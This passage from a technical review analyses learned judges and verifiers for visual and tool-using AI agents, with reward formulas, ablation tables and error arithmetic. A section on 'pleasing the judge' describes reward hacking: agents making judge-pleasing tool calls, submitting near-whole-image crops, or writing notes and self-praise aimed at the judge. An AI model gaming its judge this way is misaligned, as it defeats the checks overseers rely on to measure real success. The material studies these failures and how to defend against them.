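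A relevant crop may also have little effect on the answer. When Hou and colleagues replaced every crop on V* with a random part of the image, CodeV's reasoning changed in 82.7% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 8.9%. The model often detected the problem and then reached the same answer another way.

### One model as agent and judge

CodeV uses its judge only during training, while *FaithEyes* (July 2026) keeps its judge when the agent is in use. One model can do a task and judge the result without losing accuracy. In *LOCUS* (2026), a single model trained both to draw boxes and to check them was as accurate as two separate models, though the labels came from boxes drawn by people.

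In *FaithEyes*, the judge sees the question and the crop but not the original image. It returns "helpful" or "unhelpful" with a short reason. The agent receives a helpful crop together with the verdict and the reason. If the crop is unhelpful, the system discards it and passes on only the verdict and the reason, so that the agent can crop somewhere else or go back to the full image. (The previous section was wrong to say that the agent still sees rejected images. It does so only in a variant that the researchers used for testing.)

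The verdicts also determine part of the reward during training:

r_tool = 1 − (n_fail + n_unhelpful) / n_tool

Here n_tool is the number of tool calls, n_fail the number that crashed or returned nothing, and n_unhelpful the number that the judge rejected. If an agent makes four calls, of which one crashes and one is rejected for showing the wrong object, r_tool is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Because r_tool is a share, an agent whose only call was helpful can't raise it by making more helpful calls. The tool reward has a weight of 0.2, while a correct answer is worth 1.

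The agent receives this reward even when its answer is wrong. In a variant that rewarded only correct answers, the share of failed tool calls rose as high as 18%, and the agent then stopped using tools. That variant did not reward the agent for writing working code when it could not answer the question.

The table gives accuracy for models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Original model | CodeV | *FaithEyes* |
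|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 75.0% | 84.8% | 87.4% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.6% | 76.1% | 77.8% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 63.6% | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| MathVista | 67.9% | 71.8% | 73.1% |
| MathVerse | 45.5% | 49.2% | 51.0% |
| MathVision | 21.4% | 33.6% | 29.9% |

The same training applied to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B added 1.5 to 5.5 points on five of these benchmarks, but accuracy on MathVision fell from 53.9% to 46.1%.

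The researchers then removed the two uses of the verdict, separately and together. "Faithfulness" is the share of correct answers involving crops in which at least one crop was relevant. To make the comparison fair, the agents in this test kept their rejected crops.

| Version | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Faithfulness: V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.4% | 51.3% | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
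| Agent doesn't see verdicts | 77.8% | 49.5% | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
| Verdicts don't affect reward | 78.1% | 50.2% | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 48.4% | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |
| Far larger judge | 79.7% | 51.2% | 88.3% | 78.6% | 56.2% |

Using the verdict as a reward and showing it to the agent both helped, and combining them worked best. The reward mattered more for faithfulness, while showing the verdict mattered slightly more for accuracy. Using a larger judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, with over 30 times as many parameters, left accuracy almost unchanged and raised faithfulness by only 1.6 to 3.1 points.

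Some of the benefit is available without training. When the researchers gave the large model's verdicts to two existing agents, Thyme improved on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, while DeepEyes improved on four but lost 2.3 points on HR-Bench 8K. An agent that has not learned to use verdicts may respond to them badly.

Judging each crop takes about 1,500 tokens, but discarding bad crops saves more than that. Including the judge's tokens, *FaithEyes* used 14% to 25% fewer tokens than DeepEyes and Thyme on the three perception benchmarks. The reported saving over CodeV is 25% to 54%, but this figure is doubtful. *FaithEyes* reports that CodeV made more than three tool calls per question on the two high-resolution benchmarks, while Hou and colleagues found that it made three or more calls on at most 1% of questions, so the two groups probably ran it differently.

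### What "helpful" means

*FaithEyes* first trained its judge on tool calls from recorded solutions in an existing dataset. The researchers labelled the calls by their number and order, without looking at the crops. If a solution contained one call, they labelled it helpful. If it contained two, they labelled the first unhelpful and the second helpful.

This rule will often be right, because an agent that crops twice may have missed the first time. But an agent may also zoom in on a table and then on a cup on it, in which case both crops helped. Hou and colleagues' results also show that a single crop can be irrelevant even when the answer is correct.

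Qwen3-VL-235B then wrote a reason for each label. The prompt gave it the verdict to justify and an instruction not to mention this hint. If a crop labelled unhelpful did contain the object, the model had to blame imprecise cropping. The researchers evidently expected such cases, but they also wanted the judge to reject large, careless crops, which may justify some of these labels. The model was still explaining verdicts it had not reached itself, so a judge trained on its reasons may learn to defend verdicts as well as reach them.

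The faithfulness scores have a related weakness, because they also come from Qwen3-VL-235B, though with a different prompt. If that model judges the relevance of crops in an unusual way, *FaithEyes* may have learned the same bias from the written reasons and scored well for sharing it. CodeV learned from a different judge, so it would not have this advantage. The comparison with the larger judge has the same problem, since one model both trained the agent and scored it. Small differences in the table are therefore hard to interpret, but the drop from 53.1% to 4.6% on HR-Bench 8K is too large for a shared bias to explain easily. Scores from people or an unrelated model would settle whether shared bias affected the results.

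The judge in *FaithEyes* decides whether a crop shows what the question is about. Even a perfect judge of this kind would not be a verifier in the sense of the household-robot test, because a crop is a true piece of the image. It can be irrelevant, but it can't be false like the label "apple" on a tomato. The agent can also misread a relevant crop. And because the judge isn't given the original image, it can't tell whether the crop shows the right one of two similar objects. If the question is about the mailbox to the left of a woman, the judge may rate a close-up of a different mailbox as helpful.

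The ablations confirm that helpfulness and correctness are only weakly related. With both uses of the verdict removed, the agent made almost no relevant crops on HR-Bench 8K, but its average accuracy on the perception benchmarks fell by only 3.3 points. It apparently answered most questions from the full image.

The judge also shares the agent's weights, and models tend to accept their own errors more readily than those of others. Here the error is a badly placed crop, which the judge examines without seeing the reasoning that led to it. The small gap between this judge and the far larger one suggests that the problem is mild for crops, though judging whether an answer is correct would be a harder test.

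### Pleasing the judge

A verdict used as a reward gives the agent a reason to satisfy the judge, whether or not that helps with the task. In *FaithEyes*, the weight of the tool reward controls how strong this incentive is. Let p be the agent's chance of a correct answer, h its average r_tool, and λ the weight. Leaving out the other parts of the reward, the agent can expect

p + λh

A change in behaviour that raises h by Δh and lowers p by Δp is therefore a net gain whenever λΔh > Δp. A rise of 10 points in helpful calls offsets a loss of up to 2 points of accuracy at λ = 0.2, and up to 8 points at λ = 0.8.

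The experiments fit this calculation. The researchers tried weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Accuracy was highest at 0.2 and fell at the larger weights, most sharply on reasoning tasks, where a crop often helps little. Raising the weight above 0.2 hardly improved faithfulness. The researchers describe the result as trading correctness for "judge-pleasing calls".

A small weight doesn't remove the problem entirely. The training method compares 12 attempts at the same question by subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all 12 answers are wrong and the attempts differ only in their tool rewards, the division cancels the weight, and the judge's verdicts alone determine what the agent learns from that question. This may be useful, since a good crop is a step towards solving a hard problem, but any mistakes by the judge then have their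 full effect.

If a judge checks only whether the object is visible in a crop, a model can usually pass just by submitting a crop of nearly the whole image. Hou and colleagues say they instructed their judge to consider the crop's main content, but their published prompt only has it check whether the crop clearly contains an object from the question. They also relied on earlier training with examples of tight crops. During reinforcement learning, CodeV's responses became shorter and it made fewer tool calls while its rewards rose, which is some evidence that it was not earning rewards by adding unnecessary text or tool calls.

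Judges that read text can also be persuaded by it. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for visual reasoning, gives the lowest score to any answer that contains notes to the judge or praise for its own quality. CodeV and *FaithEyes* both prevent this when judging crops by hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge.

A verifier trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for giving the right verdict can earn much of that reward by guessing or by relying on surface patterns (*OmniVerifier-M1*, 2026).

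An unreliable judge can also harm training even when the model being trained doesn't exploit it. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026), a prompted language model compared answers with reference answers and was consistent in only 78.6% of 273 difficult cases. When the researchers trained a vision-language model with a judge of this kind instead of their structured checks of the answer and of what the model had seen, it scored 1.7 to 8.2 points lower on all nine benchmarks.

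## What an unreliable check does to a whole system

Every verifier described so far accepts some wrong outputs and rejects some correct ones. How these errors affect an agent also depends on how often the tool is wrong and what the agent does after a rejection.

### Errors among the accepted outputs

Let e be the tool's error rate, α the verifier's false acceptance rate and τ the share of correct outputs that it accepts. (The earlier formula for verifier gain wrote the last two as a and t.) Out of N outputs, eN are wrong, and the verifier accepts eαN of them. The other (1 − e)N are correct, and it accepts (1 − e)τN of those. The share of errors among the accepted outputs is therefore

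eα / (eα + (1 − e)τ)

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same expression for mathematical solutions that pass a check, in the special case where the verifier accepts every correct solution.

The verifier's contribution is easier to see in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is right are (1 − e)/e. Among accepted outputs they are

(1 − e)τ / (eα) = (1 − e)/e × τ/α

So acceptance multiplies the odds of being right by τ/α.

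The table assumes a tool that is wrong 30% of the time. Its rates for plain verification and MirageCheck are the averages from the main table of Jin and colleagues' medical-image study. Those verifiers judged answers to questions, not tool outputs, so the table is only an illustration. The last row uses the invented strict verifier from the household robot section, which rejects 95% of wrong outputs and 84% of acceptable ones.

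| Verifier | α | τ | τ/α | Wrong outputs accepted, per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs accepted, per 1,000 outputs | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Plain verification | 73% | 84% | 1.15 | 219 | 588 | 27% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% | 1.57 | 119 | 434 | 21% |
| Strict verifier | 5% | 16% | 3.2 | 15 | 112 | 12% |

Plain verification is barely better than no check. MirageCheck lowers the share of errors to 21% (23% using the paper's per-model averages), but also rejects 38% of correct outputs.

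Plain verification and the strict verifier both have a balanced accuracy of 55.5%, but plain verification leaves more than twice the share of errors that the strict verifier does. The strict verifier gets its lower share by accepting only 127 of every 1,000 outputs.

Many of the rejections are also mistakes. In this example, plain verification rejects 81 wrong outputs and 112 correct ones, so 58% of its rejections are false. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, 92% of the rejections would be false. Checking with a language model is useful mainly where errors are common or where people review the flagged items. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, reaches a similar conclusion.

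Errors also accumulate over a task. If a task needs five accepted outputs and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 17% without a check, 21% with plain verification and 30% with MirageCheck.

The picture improves if later checks can catch earlier errors. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a long chain in which each step adds a new error with probability g and its check catches an inherited error with probability ρ. The share of corrupted results settles at

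g / (g + ρ − gρ)

Without checks (ρ = 0), every result is eventually corrupted. With g = 5%, the share of corrupted results levels off at 16% if the verifier catches 27% of inherited errors, and at 8% if it catches 60%. These figures assume that each check is independent and that the agent repairs every error the verifier catches. An error that the verifier misses every time would pass down the whole chain.

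### After a rejection

A rejection leaves the agent without a result, and the obvious response is to try again. Suppose each attempt is independent and equally likely to be wrong. The expected number of attempts until the verifier accepts one is 1 / (eα + (1 − e)τ), which is 1.2 for plain verification, 1.8 for MirageCheck and 7.9 for the strict verifier. Retrying replaces the missing results, but the share of errors among accepted outputs stays the same. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an exact law for accepted errors and retry costs in a broader theory of what agents spend on computation.

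Many tools are deterministic, however. An object detector that receives the same image with the same settings returns the same wrong label. If the verifier's verdicts vary from call to call, each retry gives that wrong label another chance to be accepted. A wrong output with a 73% chance of acceptance on each try has a 98% chance of being accepted within three tries. An agent that always retried until acceptance would eventually accept everything, so its error rate would return to the original 30%. If the verdicts don't vary, the agent repeats a rejected call until it runs out of steps.

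Even when attempts vary, hard cases are a problem because an agent that keeps failing gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong output. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. The tests sometimes pass a wrong program, which limits accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes. When the researchers added a penalty for accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

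A retry is therefore useful only if the input, the tool or the evidence changes. The agent could crop the image more closely, correct an argument, switch to another detector or ask for the mask used to calculate a number. RSure-Agent's rule against repeating an earlier call forces such a change. Another tool may still be less accurate than usual, because rejected cases are more often hard.

Tools that change something need more care. If an agent books a flight and the confirmation looks wrong, a second call may book a second seat. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) covers calls that may have taken effect despite appearing to fail, and recommends checking the state of the external system before retrying. It also suggests that future agents could wait and check again, ask a person, or stop safely.

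### When a check is worth its cost

Let M be the cost of a missed error, over and above what it costs to catch and replace a wrong output. Let F be the cost of a false rejection and k the price of the check. Per output, the check prevents an average loss of e(1 − α)M and adds an average cost of (1 − e)(1 − τ)F + k. It is worth having if

e(1 − α)M > (1 − e)(1 − τ)F + k

Suppose a tool is wrong 30% of the time and a false rejection means a loss equal to five model calls. Plain verification uses one call and MirageCheck about nine. Plain verification is then better than no check if the loss from a missed error exceeds about 19 calls. MirageCheck is better than no check above 57 calls, but better than plain verification only above 88. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold for plain verification rises from 19 to 130. A better tool makes each check less valuable, because there are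 fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to reject wrongly.

Anand and Singh derive a similar rule but leave out the term for false rejections, so their rule overstates the benefit of checking. Their model does include a check that runs on the same equipment as the tool and fails with it. Once the agent has enough reason to suspect such a fault, the best choice is a more expensive independent check or, if that costs too much, no check at all. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole tasks and calculates how much harm a falsely passed task must cause to justify the extra checking.

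The overhead k can be well above that of a single model call. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), agents with added planning and verification made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The extra messages lengthened the agent's history, and some blocked actions led to long revision loops. RSure-Agent's overhead was much smaller.

An agent can save money by checking only suspicious outputs. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes a system that classifies network traffic with several detectors and calls a language model only when they conflict. The system called the model on 0.7% of records when all detectors worked, on 54% when one was corrupted, and on every record when two or more were. An earlier version, which weighted the detectors by their reliability, called the model on only 2% of records when one detector was persistently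 corrupted. The weights had suppressed the output of the detector that disagreed, which caused errors.

### Asking the same model twice

Another way to lower false acceptance is to ask the verifier twice and accept an output only if both verdicts are "accept". If the two verdicts were independent, plain verification's false acceptance rate would fall from 73% to 53% (0.729²). But they come from the same model looking at the same evidence. For a wrong output,

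P(both accept) = α² + φα(1 − α)

where φ is the correlation between the two verdicts. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. At φ = 0.8, the false acceptance rate is still 69%.

The second vote also rejects more correct outputs. If the votes are as correlated on correct outputs as on incorrect ones, 26.7% of accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 27.1% for one vote. With two independent votes, it would be 24.4%.

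At φ = 0.8, two verdicts on the same wrong output would differ about 8% of the time. The two small OpenAI models that compared pairs of answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) were less consistent, and about 14% of their verdicts would have changed on a second run. Claude Opus 4.8 was very consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). It judged 774 agent runs eight times each, and all eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of them. Voting can average out variation between runs, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

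This may be why large numbers of votes help so little, as in Andrade and colleagues' test on web tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the successful run from pairs of agent runs. It was right 74.7% of the time with one evaluation per run and 77.4% with sixteen. Using the calls to ask different questions seems better than repeating the same one. With three different criteria, accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% when each was used alone and 78.3% when they were combined.

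### Another model or a person

Different models make some of the same mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. A standard formula from survey sampling converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

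n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ̄, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

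When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, which could make the judges' errors look more alike, but even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Choosing a stronger or unfamiliar model does not guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of judge, and passing uncertain cases from one type of judge to the other brought only small gains. A second model can still be more useful than a second vote from the first, since Lu and colleagues' verifiers helped most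 when checking answers from another model family. A person, or a data source the verifier has not seen, should be even more independent.

People are expensive, so the agent has to decide which cases to send them. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method with a statistical guarantee. Their judge models compare two texts and report a confidence, and the system keeps a verdict only if the confidence is at least λ. The guarantee is

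P(verdict matches the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − r

where r is the rate of disagreement that the user is willing to tolerate. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled examples. The threshold λ comes from a simple procedure:

1. People label a calibration set, usually of about 500 cases.
2. Starting with a very strict threshold, a program counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. From this it calculates an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
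3. The program relaxes the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds r.

If a cheap model isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger one. If none is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The researchers tested this on conversations with chatbots, aiming for 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. The system gave a verdict in 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those. It met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the promised 90%.

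The method needs some changes before it can be used to check tool outputs. Its guarantee covers all verdicts together, so if 95% of a detector's outputs are correct, a judge that accepts everything meets a 95% target without catching any errors. A designer could instead apply the method to accepted outputs only and limit the share that are wrong. There may be no useful confidence threshold if the verifier is as confident about its false acceptances as about its correct ones. Jung and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was too high, and they used agreement among several simulated annotators instead.

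The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, although it held when the researchers tested it on texts from unfamiliar models. Escalation does not settle every case, since people agreed with each other less on the cases where the system gave no verdict (81.5%) than on the others (90.2%).

### Measuring a verifier

All of these calculations use α and τ, and estimating those requires labelling individual tool calls as correct or wrong. The outcome of the whole task is a poor substitute for these labels, for the same reasons that limit RSure-Agent's track records. The wrong outputs should also be the tool's own mistakes rather than planted errors.

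A test set may have a higher error rate than normal use, as long as the designer reports α and τ separately and puts the error rate from normal use into the formula. A figure such as "27% errors among accepted outputs" applies only to a tool that is wrong 30% of the time.

When errors are rare, measuring α takes many labels, because only wrong outputs provide information about it. Estimating an α of about 40% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 90 wrong outputs. Finding that many means labelling about 300 randomly chosen calls if the tool is wrong 30% of the time, and about 4,600 if it is wrong 2% of the time. If the error rate is e, a sample of 1/e calls (50 at 2%) has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 3/e calls has a 5% chance.

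*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) also finds a threshold near 1/e and argues that better models are harder to audit. But its main theorem concerns calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so it sets no limit on how well α or τ can be measured. The paper also gives two different growth rates for the number of labels needed, 1/e and 1/e². An alternative proof in the appendix compares cases that all have the same calibration error, so it cannot show that this error is hard to estimate. The sample sizes above rely only on the binomial distribution.

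Another model's verdicts cannot replace labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that two models may agree because both are right or because they share an error. The paper pairs each claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A designer could use such pairs to find some of a verifier's errors without labels, but not those where it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

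Repeated verdicts also need to be checked against labels, because a single figure for consistency would combine cases where every attempt gives the right verdict with cases where every attempt gives the same wrong one. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, separates the two.

### Correcting a measured success rate

Developers often use a verifier's acceptance rate as an estimate of how often a tool or agent succeeds. In the example above, plain verification accepts 80.6% of the outputs of a tool that is right 70% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If p is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, then p = (1 − e)τ + eα, and solving for the share of correct outputs gives

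1 − e = (p − α) / (τ − α)

With the rates from the example, this is (0.806 − 0.729) / (0.840 − 0.729), or about 70%. The correction gives the average success rate but doesn't identify which accepted outputs are wrong.

The correction is also sensitive to estimation errors when the verifier is weak, because its denominator is then small. If the estimate of α were three points too high, the corrected success rate would be 59%, and if it were three points too low, the rate would be 76%. With MirageCheck, the same errors would give 65% and 74%.

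Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of labels. For a judge with a τ of 90% and an α of 30%, about 200 labels can be enough for an interval less than ten points wide. Fiedler (2026) emphasises in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance grows with 1/(τ − α)². Other things being equal, plain verification in the example would therefore need about 30 times as many labels.

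Reusing old labels can be worse than not correcting at all. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, Fiedler found a τ − α of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison of the two models, a correction based on shared labels ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. A verifier's error rates may also change when a developer replaces or updates the tool it checks, so each new version needs some labels of its own.
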